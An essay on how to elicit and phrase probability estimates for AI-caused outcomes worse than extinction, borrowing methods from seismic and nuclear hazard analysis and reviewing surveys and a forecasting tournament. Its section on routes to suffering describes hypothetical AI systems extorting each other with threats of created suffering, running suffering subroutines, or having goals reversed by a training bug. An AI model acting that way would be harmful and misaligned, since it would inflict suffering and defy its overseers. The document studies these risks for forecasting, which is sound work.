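# Eliciting probabilities for AI outcomes worse than extinction: what seismic and nuclear hazard analysis can teach

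## Extreme-suffering outcomes and the language of rare hazards

An extreme-suffering outcome is a future that contains far more suffering than Earth's history so far, and that people judge to be worse than human extinction. Researchers call the risk of such a future an s-risk (suffering risk). Since the mid-2010s, a small group of philosophers and AI researchers has argued that advanced AI could cause such an outcome. The probability matters to anyone deciding which dangers to work on, but the few published estimates are mostly personal guesses.

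Seismologists and nuclear engineers have a related problem. Decisions about how strong to build a reactor, or whether a mountain is a safe place to bury waste, depend most on events so rare that no one has observed them. Where analysts lack data, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Their decades of practice, including some instructive failures, make their work an obvious place to look for help with AI forecasts.

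### Worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to leave bed as worse than dying. They argue that a civilisation can likewise suffer a fate worse than extinction. They define an s-risk as the risk of an outcome that would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history so far.

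The scale of suffering doesn't by itself determine whether a future is worse than extinction. In a future with 10²⁰ people, one in a hundred of them living in torment, there would be 10¹⁸ wretched lives but also 99 times as many good ones. Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome and distinguish it from a net suffering outcome, in which people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones. They use a crude scoring rule in which a happy life counts +1, a life that never happens counts 0 and an unhappy life counts −1. By that rule the future with 10²⁰ people scores higher than extinction, and a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept it. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer an empty universe. Whether an outcome is worse than extinction therefore depends on a moral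 judgement as well as on the amount of suffering. Even the classical utilitarian would always want to avoid a world where unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all the generations that will ever live.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts extinction, which eliminates experience, with extreme-suffering outcomes, which fill the future with terrible experience. The two can happen together. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish describe an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. They also describe an AI that keeps humans as something like pets, which limits what humanity can become but does not cause immense suffering. A forecaster can therefore infer rather little about the probability of extreme suffering from the probability of human extinction from AI, even if the same loss of control could lead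 to either.

### Routes that involve AI

Suffering could arise as an unintended by-product. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives slavery and factory farming as precedents. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020, because that was the cheap way to make meat. With AI, the suffering could occur in digital minds, meaning software capable of experience. A powerful AI with a lot of work to do might build many subordinate agents. Pain evolved in animals because it steers behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI indifferent to suffering might give its workers something similar if that were the most efficient way to run them. An AI that simulated the evolution of life in enough detail might also recreate the suffering of animals.

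All of this depends on whether software can suffer, which is an open question in philosophy and neuroscience. Sotala and Gloor note that suffering would arise by accident less often if it requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) were divided on whether digital minds would have positive welfare overall in the first decade of their existence.

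Sotala and Gloor also report an opposing argument from West, that efficiency will reduce suffering. West thinks people are mostly lazy rather than evil. On this view, they farm animals cruelly because it is cheap, and would stop if meat grown from cells were cheaper. West concedes that this doesn't rule out massive suffering in future, since the cheapest method could still be cruel.

One familiar deliberate route to extreme suffering is a sadistic or vengeful ruler with much better technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group devoted to s-risks, works mainly on a less familiar one, conflict between AI systems. Suppose two powerful AIs have incompatible goals, and one threatens to create something the other is built to prevent, such as suffering. If bargaining breaks down, the threatening AI may carry out its threat, even though neither system values suffering for its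 own sake and both end up worse off than under a deal. Human wars often start this way, and political scientists have studied why rational parties fail to settle. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the same research group, lists traits that might make such a breakdown more likely, including spite, vengefulness and a taste for risk.

The last route is a failed attempt at alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals its designers intend. Most goals an AI might acquire by mistake have nothing to do with suffering. But if designers almost succeed in teaching an AI to care about suffering, its decisions will depend on suffering, and a small error could lead it to increase suffering instead of reducing it. DiGiovanni calls this a near miss and mentions a harmless instance at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but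 a bug trained it to produce them instead. Some progress on alignment could therefore raise the chance of an extreme-suffering outcome while lowering the chance of extinction.

DiGiovanni also gives general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals they would rather pursue than creating suffering. People disagree about how much this should lower an estimate. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than extinction, whereas Sotala and Gloor thought the two were comparably likely.

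### Nothing to count

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire as a frequency, by counting houses and fires, and anyone with the same records can check the result. There are no such records for extreme-suffering outcomes, because none has ever happened. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that extinction from AI is a hypothesis people should not test, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. Both points apply to extreme suffering too. Laboratory work can study some of the contributing factors, but Taylor says that researchers cannot yet simulate a high-stakes conflict between advanced AIs faithfully enough to confirm that their measurements predict anything about it, and may never be able to.

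A probability for such an event can only be a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is given what they know, and two reasonable people can hold different ones. Many such numbers already appear in public argument about AI. Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A month later the mathematician Gowers (2026) remarked in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that in some circles a 30% chance within five years would not count as extreme. Neither figure records how often anything has happened. That is no objection to them, but a listener cannot tell whether a degree of belief rests on careful work or on a mood.

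### What hazard analysts calculate

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely ground motion from earthquakes is to exceed each of various levels at a particular place within a given period (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*). Engineers need these estimates to design buildings there, and regulators need them to decide whether the designs are adequate.

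In probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's own method, analysts trace the chains of component failures, human errors and outside events that could lead to an accident at a plant, and estimate how often each chain would do so. The seismic calculation is one of the inputs, since an earthquake can start several chains at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires such an assessment from every company with a combined licence to build and run a reactor, and the company must upgrade it every four years until the reactor shuts down permanently.

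At Yucca Mountain, the Nevada ridge that the United States chose for its most radioactive waste, seismologists did most of their work at an annual probability of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, which is suitable for ordinary design. Burying waste for millennia required considering much smaller probabilities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) requires the Department of Energy to exclude from its assessments any event with less than one chance in 100,000,000 a year, or 10⁻⁸.

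Analysts present their results as a hazard curve, a graph of the yearly probability of exceeding each level of severity. As a toy example, suppose a site has two sources of earthquakes. One fault produces a large earthquake every 100,000 years on average, and the resulting shaking at the site exceeds 0.5 g half the time, 1 g one time in ten and 2 g one time in a hundred (g is the acceleration due to gravity). A second fault produces a moderate earthquake every 1,000 years, and the shaking exceeds 0.5 g one time in 50 and 1 g one time in 5,000, and never reaches 2 g. To find the yearly probability of exceeding a given level, the analyst multiplies the yearly chance of an earthquake on each fault by the chance that its shaking exceeds that level, then adds the two results.

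| Shaking exceeds | Large earthquake | Moderate earthquake | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 g | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 g | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Plotting the right-hand column against severity gives the hazard curve, which necessarily falls as severity rises. The moderate earthquake accounts for most of the hazard at 0.5 g and none of it at 2 g, so an analyst who studied only common, moderate events would learn little about the worst ones.

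The multiplication also explains how people can talk sensibly about a probability of 10⁻⁸ a year. That is roughly once in 100 million years, and Yucca Mountain is only about 10 million years old. But Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, point out that an event with a tiny annual probability need not be extremely unusual. The main faults there produce a big earthquake every 50,000 to 100,000 years, so shaking at the 10⁻⁶ level is what the worst one in ten or twenty of those earthquakes would cause, and seismologists know something about earthquakes of that kind.

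A hazard curve for suffering would show, for each amount of suffering, the probability that the future exceeds it. Nobody has drawn one from data, and there is no agreed unit for suffering. The curve's shape would still matter, because DiGiovanni's case for concentrating on the worst futures rests on the assumption that some of them are far worse than typical ones, which is a claim about how slowly the curve falls.

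### Chance and ignorance

Two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance don't shake a site equally hard. Hazard analysts call this spread aleatory variability, the part of the outcome that they model as chance. They may also have several models that explain past earthquakes about equally well but give different answers for the next one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce. Analysts usually handle it with a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a different model or parameter value, weighted by how credible the experts find it.

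Whether an uncertainty counts as randomness or as lack of knowledge depends on the model. A forecaster might treat a near miss in AI training as random, with some chance of a reversed goal on each run, though someone who read the code beforehand might have found the bug and known the outcome.

As events get rarer, hazard estimates depend more on what analysts don't know about earthquakes in general. In 2004 a group of seismologists met to discuss the extreme shaking that the Yucca Mountain study had estimated at very low probabilities. *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2006) describes an analysis by one of the participants, Gabriel Toro. At an annual probability of 10⁻⁴, chance variation between earthquakes dominated the hazard. At 10⁻⁸, uncertainty about the models also contributed significantly.

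*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often can't examine the models, and developers train these systems by optimisation instead of building them from parts they understand. Extreme suffering adds uncertainty about whether software can suffer, which also comes from missing knowledge and not from chance. If it can't, several of the routes to extreme suffering are impossible everywhere and permanently.

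### From a yearly rate to a period

Hazard analysts quote rates per year, while people who worry about AI usually discuss risk over a decade or a century. If an event has a constant probability r each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ, which is very nearly rT when rT is small. An annual probability of 10⁻⁸ therefore gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 years.

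US waste regulators have stated the same threshold both for a whole period and per year. Under an earlier wording of the NRC's rule, *Limits on performance assessments*, the Department of Energy left out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring within 10,000 years. The later wording puts the threshold at one in 100,000,000 per year. The units are easy to mix up. Hanks and colleagues' 2013 report gives the figure for the repository's 10,000-year lifetime as "10⁻⁴/yr", when it should be 10⁻⁴ for the whole lifetime. Read literally, "10⁻⁴/yr" is 10,000 times too high.

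The shortcut fails when the product isn't small. A rate of 10⁻⁴ a year over 10,000 years gives a probability of about 63%, not 100%. The full formula fails when the uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose an analyst can't tell whether the true rate is zero or 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and thinks the two equally likely. The average rate is still 10⁻⁴ a year, but the chance of at least one event in 10,000 years is only about 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the event can't happen at all.

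AI forecasts look more like this second case. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is constant, but there is little reason to think it is, because AI systems change from month to month. Whether digital minds can suffer is also not a chance event that recurs each year. For an extreme-suffering outcome, a probability by a stated date is easier to interpret than a yearly rate, and converting between them requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time.

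### What makes such a number credible

Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extreme suffering against a series of outcomes, so its credibility has to depend on how people arrived at the probability and how they treat it afterwards.

A second expert panel should be able to reproduce the probability a first panel gives for an extreme-suffering outcome. If equally qualified experts, given the same question and evidence, would arrive at a probability a thousand times higher, the first panel's figure mostly reflects the choice of experts. Budnitz and colleagues, the committee whose rules for expert panels became the SSHAC process, reviewed the major American seismic hazard studies of the 1980s and concluded that their results differed because of procedure rather than technical matters. Better procedure could therefore bring panels' estimates closer together, though two panels may also agree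 because they share a mistake.

The number should be coherent, meaning that it is consistent, under the rules of probability, with everything else the same people believe. An expert who gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of extreme suffering from AI conflict this century can't also give a 1 in 10,000 chance of extreme suffering from AI by any route over the same period. Such mistakes are easy to make with small numbers, and another person can catch them without knowing anything about AI.

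A probability estimate should come with the reasons behind it. Touzet and colleagues want every estimate tied to a scenario that traces each step from the source of danger to the harm, with the uncertainty stated. Readers can then see which steps rest on evidence and which are guesses, and can dispute one step without rejecting the rest.

Finally, the estimate should respond to evidence. At the 2004 workshop, the seismologists discussed rocks near Yucca Mountain that had stood precariously balanced for tens of thousands of years and that strong enough shaking would have toppled. They concluded that analysts could use such evidence to reduce the weight of any branch of the logic tree that predicted shaking that strong, or to remove the branch. A panel on extreme suffering has no comparable physical record, but it could say beforehand what would change its estimate. For instance, it could say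 how far the estimate would move if spite emerged in AI agents under ordinary training.

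## Defining the outcome to be forecast

A panel can't say what would change its estimate until its members agree on what they are estimating. An s-risk is usually defined as a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth to date. Suppose people settle a million planets and live on each much as they do here now. Within a few thousand years, their civilisation would have experienced more suffering than Earth has in its whole history because of its size, though most of its people might still be glad to be alive. A forecaster could reasonably assign a probability of 10% to that future and one in 100,000 to a galaxy of torture chambers, and both figures would be estimates of "s-risk".

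### The published estimates

The researchers who have written most about s-risks have mostly described their likelihood with comparisons and adjectives. Sotala and Gloor judged s-risks about as probable as extinction but gave no figure or date. They based this judgment on arguments about how suffering on such a scale could arise, without a survey or a model. In *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, a Future of Life Institute interview about their paper, Sotala said some colleagues thought extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction, though that depended on many assumptions. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than extinction.

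These people may not disagree, because they may have different outcomes in mind. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Shulman that shows how much this matters. It concerns civilisations that build computers to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. If a unit of energy can produce equal amounts of either, even a slight bias towards kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering. A net suffering outcome, with more unhappy lives than happy ones, therefore looks unlikely. But the same technology makes an astronomical suffering outcome more likely, since someone might build the suffering machines to extort concessions from people who care. A forecaster who accepts the argument should therefore assign a lower probability to net suffering but a higher one to astronomical suffering.

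A second definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016), which defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni uses the same wording. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) explains that "significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering. The 2016 paper also describes such scenarios as often underestimated, again without giving a number.

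Defining a significant event relative to expected future suffering makes the threshold depend on the forecaster. Suppose two people call an event significant if it would produce at least a tenth of the suffering they each expect from the future as a whole. An optimist who expects 10 units has a threshold of 1 and would count an event that produces 5, but a pessimist who expects 1,000 units has a threshold of 100 and would not. The pessimist could easily report a lower s-risk than the optimist.

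Baumann calls the probability of s-risks non-negligible, and Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023) reports the same claim from Baumann's 2022 book. The fullest defence of it is the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*. The Center argues that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering, so at least one of them is more likely to occur than any single one. Human cruelty and indifference have caused mass suffering before, and future technology and larger populations could multiply it. The Center accepts that nobody can calculate the precise probability.

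These are reasons to take the subject seriously, but "non-negligible" is hard to use as an estimate. The Center says that any cut-off for ignoring a risk, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, feels somewhat arbitrary, and it doesn't choose one. American waste regulators set theirs at 10⁻⁸ a year, so an engineer can argue that an event falls above or below it. The argument that there are many routes to such outcomes also gets stronger as the definition gets looser. For example, the Center's list includes factory farming spread across the galaxy, a future that some people would hate but still prefer to extinction.

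A plain number is hard to find. In *How likely are s-risks*, a forum reader asked whether anyone had published even rough probabilities. The person who replied gave no figure and said the field had no consensus. The reader then asked for an order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

Another forum post, *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)*, concerns only people alive today. One commenter there listed what a single route, blackmail between AIs, would require. Someone would have to solve alignment, a second AI would have to appear before the first had taken control, and the misaligned one would have to prefer this kind of blackmail to its other options. Suffering among people alive today only partly overlaps with s-risk defined by total suffering, because eight billion people could suffer horribly for the rest of their natural lives without coming near the total for Earth's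 history.

### What surveys of AI researchers ask

Surveys of AI researchers have produced probabilities for broad categories of outcomes that include extreme suffering. Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential-risk estimates and warned that it is often hard to know exactly what someone is estimating. In that database, 5% is the median estimate from a 2008 conference for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100. It is also the estimate from a 2017 survey of AI experts for a long-run impact on humanity that was "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)". The 2017 wording set no date and left each respondent to decide what besides extinction was bad enough to include, so a researcher worried about permanent torture and one worried about a quick death for everyone would have answered the same question.

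In 2023, AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, used a more definite wording, asking for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 1,321 researchers answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

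This question combines some extreme-suffering outcomes with extinction and leaves out others, so a 5% answer reveals very little about how likely the respondent thinks extreme suffering is. The respondent might assign 5% to extinction and nothing to a future of torture, or the reverse. The answer implies only that they should assign no more than 5% to extreme suffering that comes with human extinction or disempowerment. A future in which humans stay in charge and run their economy on digital minds in misery would not count as a yes. Baumann's table of s-risks and existential risks classifies such "suffering subroutines" only as an s-risk and an empty universe only as an existential risk.

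Some figures for AI risk are estimates of lost expected value rather than probabilities of an event. Aird lists an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, a number Christiano said was made up. That loss corresponds to a 10% chance of failure if failure means extinction and extinction has a value of zero, but to only a 5% chance if failure means a future as bad as the good one is good (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90). The same estimate therefore implies a lower probability of failure when the assumed outcome is worse.

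Asking about "value" in general leaves the outcome ambiguous. One question in a survey on existential risk asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been. A reader wondered whether "drastically" meant a ratio or an absolute amount. A future 99.9% as good as possible is not drastically worse as a ratio, but the missing 0.1% of an astronomically large future is itself astronomical in absolute terms. The person who wrote the question had meant a ratio and had expected that to be clear.

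Small additions to the wording can also change the event. Kestin and Soares asked people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026 the 2023 question, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most of the gap between the attendees and the AI researchers probably comes from who chose to attend. But someone who expects governments to step in could give 50% to Kestin and Soares's question and 5% to the original without contradiction. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the outcome in an earlier forecasting project included both extinction and a collapse in population together with a large fall in human wellbeing.

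Some experts won't answer such questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey. He declined after reading it, and argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assumed the existential-risk point of view and so promoted it. A survey on suffering would probably deter even more people, leaving only respondents who already found the idea plausible.

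### Facts and disputed judgements

Some parts of the question are about events: how many minds there will be, how long they will last, what will happen to them, and whether they can escape it. The answers are unknown, but an observer who watched the whole future could write them down.

The same observer might still be unable to settle three other questions. The first is which systems can suffer. There may be a fact about this, but there is no agreed test, so two people could know everything about how a machine works and still disagree about whether it feels anything. The second is how to compare intensities, such as an hour of agony with a year of boredom, or a person's pain with whatever corresponds to it in software. The third is when a life, or a whole world, is worse than none, which is a moral question.

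Even the seemingly solid part of the definition, "all the suffering in Earth's history", depends on these judgements. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and farms now kill that many land animals in less than two years. Someone who thinks chickens suffer much as people do will therefore set a far higher baseline than someone who counts only humans. Including hundreds of millions of years of wild animals would raise it further.

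Baumann describes a proposal by Althaus to separate facts from values using two ratios. The first is normative: how much happiness it takes to make up for a unit of suffering. The second is the expected ratio of suffering to happiness in the future. If the product of the two is above 1, the expected suffering outweighs the expected happiness. For example, if it takes 10 units of happiness to make up for one of suffering, and the future is expected to contain a fifth as much suffering as happiness, the product is 2. Someone who thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one of suffering gets 0.2 from the same forecast.

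This helps explain why two people with the same expectations can have different priorities, but it doesn't fully separate facts from values. To say that the future contains a fifth as much suffering as happiness, a forecaster must first decide which beings count and how to measure what they feel. A panel's estimates of the expected ratio would therefore reflect its members' philosophy of mind as well as their forecasts.

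### How far experts disagree about digital minds

Caviola and Saad measured some of this disagreement in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They told respondents to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

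Most respondents thought such minds were probably possible in principle, with a median probability of 90%. The median probability that one would exist by 2040 was 40% overall, but 50.5% among the digital-minds researchers and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so that gap may not mean much.

Answers varied more on questions about what digital minds would be like. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long digital minds would then take to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans. The median was 5 years, but the mean was 89 years, even after excluding people who answered "never". The middle half of estimates for the share of digital minds that humans would create on purpose spanned 85 percentage points.

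Respondents rated whether digital minds' total welfare would be positive or negative ten years after the first digital mind, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5, the mean was 4.4, and 20% of the 52 people who answered expected a negative total. That 20% is a share of people's best guesses, not the probability of an extreme-suffering outcome. A slightly negative total needn't involve extreme suffering, and a positive one could include billions of minds in agony if enough others were happy.

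Several respondents objected to the questions themselves. Some doubted that anyone can compare a human's welfare with a machine's, or add up welfare across individuals. Some of them thought a question about minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare might be meaningless. Caviola and Saad considered telling respondents how to count digital minds, since a single model may run as thousands of copies, but they couldn't find a suitable rule. The survey also left out minds below a minimum capacity for welfare, although one respondent expected these simpler minds to become so numerous that their total capacity would match humanity's within a year or two.

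As Caviola and Saad say, the sample probably contains too many people who already take digital minds seriously. Including more sceptics would widen the range of answers on whether such minds are possible, but it wouldn't make the questions about comparing and adding up welfare any easier.

### An axis without a unit

Seismologists who forecast ground shaking agree on what they are forecasting. An accelerometer fixed to the ground records the ground's acceleration, and two seismologists reading the same record will agree on the peak once they settle on a convention for which direction of motion to use. They can disagree about how often shaking will reach 1 g and still mean the same thing by 1 g. Their forecast covers only the shaking, and engineers later calculate how much damage it would do to a particular building.

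*Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) contains the nearest thing to a hazard curve for suffering. Expected suffering is the average amount of suffering across all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Under the essay's "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis", the worst 1% of futures contribute nearly all of that average. If this is true, someone trying to reduce expected suffering should concentrate on worst cases.

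The mathematics is sound as long as S is a number, but it is hard to express suffering as a single number. In a simple example, there are only two bad futures. One has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and contains 10¹⁶ years of mild distress, spread over an enormous number of farmed animals. The other has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and contains 10¹³ years of agony. To put both on one axis, an analyst must decide how many years of mild distress are as bad as a year of agony. The table gives the probability that suffering exceeds each level for answers of 10 and one million.

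| Suffering exceeds (years of mild distress) | One year of agony = 10 | One year of agony = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| 10¹⁷ | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The probability of every event is the same in both columns of results. With an exchange rate of 10, the future of agony is the milder of the two and contributes about 0.01% of expected suffering, but with a rate of a million, it is the worst case and contributes about 91%. Whether worst cases dominate therefore depends here on the exchange rate, which no observation could determine. Some people also hold that no amount of mild distress is as bad as torture, and for them the two futures don't belong on the same axis.

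A panel could still draw a hazard curve if, like seismologists, it forecast only a measurable quantity. The horizontal axis could be the number of years that minds of a specified kind spend in a specified condition. Readers could then judge for themselves how bad that would be, much as engineers use a building's strength to estimate the damage from a given level of shaking.

### A question someone could answer

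Here is a vague question of the usual sort: "How likely is it that advanced AI will lead to astronomical suffering?" It has no date and no threshold, and it leaves open whose suffering counts and how much AI must have to do with it. A version that avoids these faults might read:

> Between 2027 and the end of 2100, will minds spend a total of at least 100 trillion years in inescapable distress that AI systems cause or undergo?

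Here, a mind is a living human, a computer simulation of a whole human brain, or an AI system that keeps a lasting model of itself and uses it to plan. Inescapable distress is a state that a mind would give up nearly everything else it wants to end, but can't end. AI systems cause the distress if they do most of the work of putting minds into it or keeping them there, which includes cases where a dictator uses AI systems as jailers. Time is measured in clock time, and each separately running copy of a mind counts separately. With these definitions, an observer who knew every event, including what happened inside the machines, could say whether the outcome had occurred without holding any opinion about consciousness.

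If roughly 100 billion people have lived, nearly all for less than a century, humans have lived for under 10 trillion years in total. The threshold of 100 trillion years of agony is more than ten times that total, even if humans had spent all of those years in agony. A trillion minds in agony for a hundred years would reach it. Anyone who also counts animals needs a much higher threshold, so the panel should estimate a probability for each of several thresholds. These estimates would form a curve measured in years of agony, a unit everyone can count.

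The contested judgements then become conditions. *If* every mind on the list can suffer, and *if* a year of inescapable distress is as bad in any of them as a year of agony in a person, then a yes means more suffering than in all of human history. Anyone who rejects a condition can change it. Suppose a panel gives 2% for the full list of minds, and 0.1% when the list contains only humans and brain simulations. A reader who is 90% sure that self-modelling AI systems can suffer should arrive at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 1.8%. A reader who is only 5% sure gets about 0.2%. They differ ninefold while agreeing with every forecast the panel made. (The sum assumes that the event is equally likely whether or not such systems can suffer, which could be wrong if proof of their suffering led people to stop.)

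Developers could train a system never to resist a state that it finds unbearable, and this definition of distress would not count that system. It might also count a system that struggles hard against something but feels nothing. Other definitions would have other flaws, so a panel might want to answer the question under two or three definitions.

A classical utilitarian could not conclude from a yes answer alone that the future is worse than extinction. The panel would also have to forecast how many years minds spend in states they would give up nearly everything else to keep. Someone who believes that nothing can make up for torture would not need that number.

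## How the form of the question changes small probabilities

People who agree exactly on what they are forecasting can still give very different probabilities depending on whether they have to write a percentage or complete the phrase "1 in ...". The clearest evidence comes from a large forecasting exercise in 2022 and concerns human extinction rather than extreme suffering.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

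The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or long-run risks. Over four stages, participants first forecast privately, then compared their reasons in teams, and eventually superforecasters and experts argued with each other. The institute paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful and set money aside for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

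One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by each of three dates. Hadshar gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts:

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median probabilities of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts for extinction from any cause by 2100.

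Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures reflect views at that time. The experts had also volunteered for months of unusual work. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction from AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The experts began with a median of 6% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters with 0.5%, and this twelvefold gap shrank to eightfold. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris that he didn't put much weight even on that narrowing, partly because of what was in the news at the time.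 Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### The same people, asked twice

Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the questions to 912 members of the public, recruited through an online survey platform. Williams notes that they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first wondered what the tournament had added if random people on the internet would have given much the same answers.

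The institute then surveyed the same group again, but first showed them eight to ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
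|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government might reorganise its whole economy in response to the first estimate but hire no extra staff in response to the second.

The estimates for AI relative to all causes hardly changed, though. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Dividing one median by another is crude, but respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers and very little idea of the absolute level of risk.

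In later work with the public, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger said these people might be very badly calibrated, or might just mean that they think the risk is very low, and he wasn't sure how to treat their answers.

### Why the answers fell

The percentage scale may be part of the explanation. Most percentages people see, such as the chance of rain or of a candidate winning, lie between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is barely possible may therefore write 1% or 2% rather than 0.00001%, which looks like the result of a calculation they haven't done. People see "1 in X", however, mostly for lotteries and freak accidents, where X is large.

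Some surveys have made the problem worse by leaving out small probabilities. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* points out that the lowest available answer in a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". A respondent who thought the risk was one in a million had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 1%. But people can give very small probabilities on a percentage scale if it allows them. The superforecasters answered in percentages, and their median for 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

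Anchoring could also have produced the drop. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to start from it and adjust too little, even if the number is irrelevant. Respondents who had just read about lightning and presidents had seen very small numbers.

A third possibility is that many respondents thought only "very unlikely" and then looked for a number to express it. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By Karger's account, when a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%, five times the AI experts' median. If 15% can express optimism, then 2% and 1 in 30 million could both express "very unlikely".

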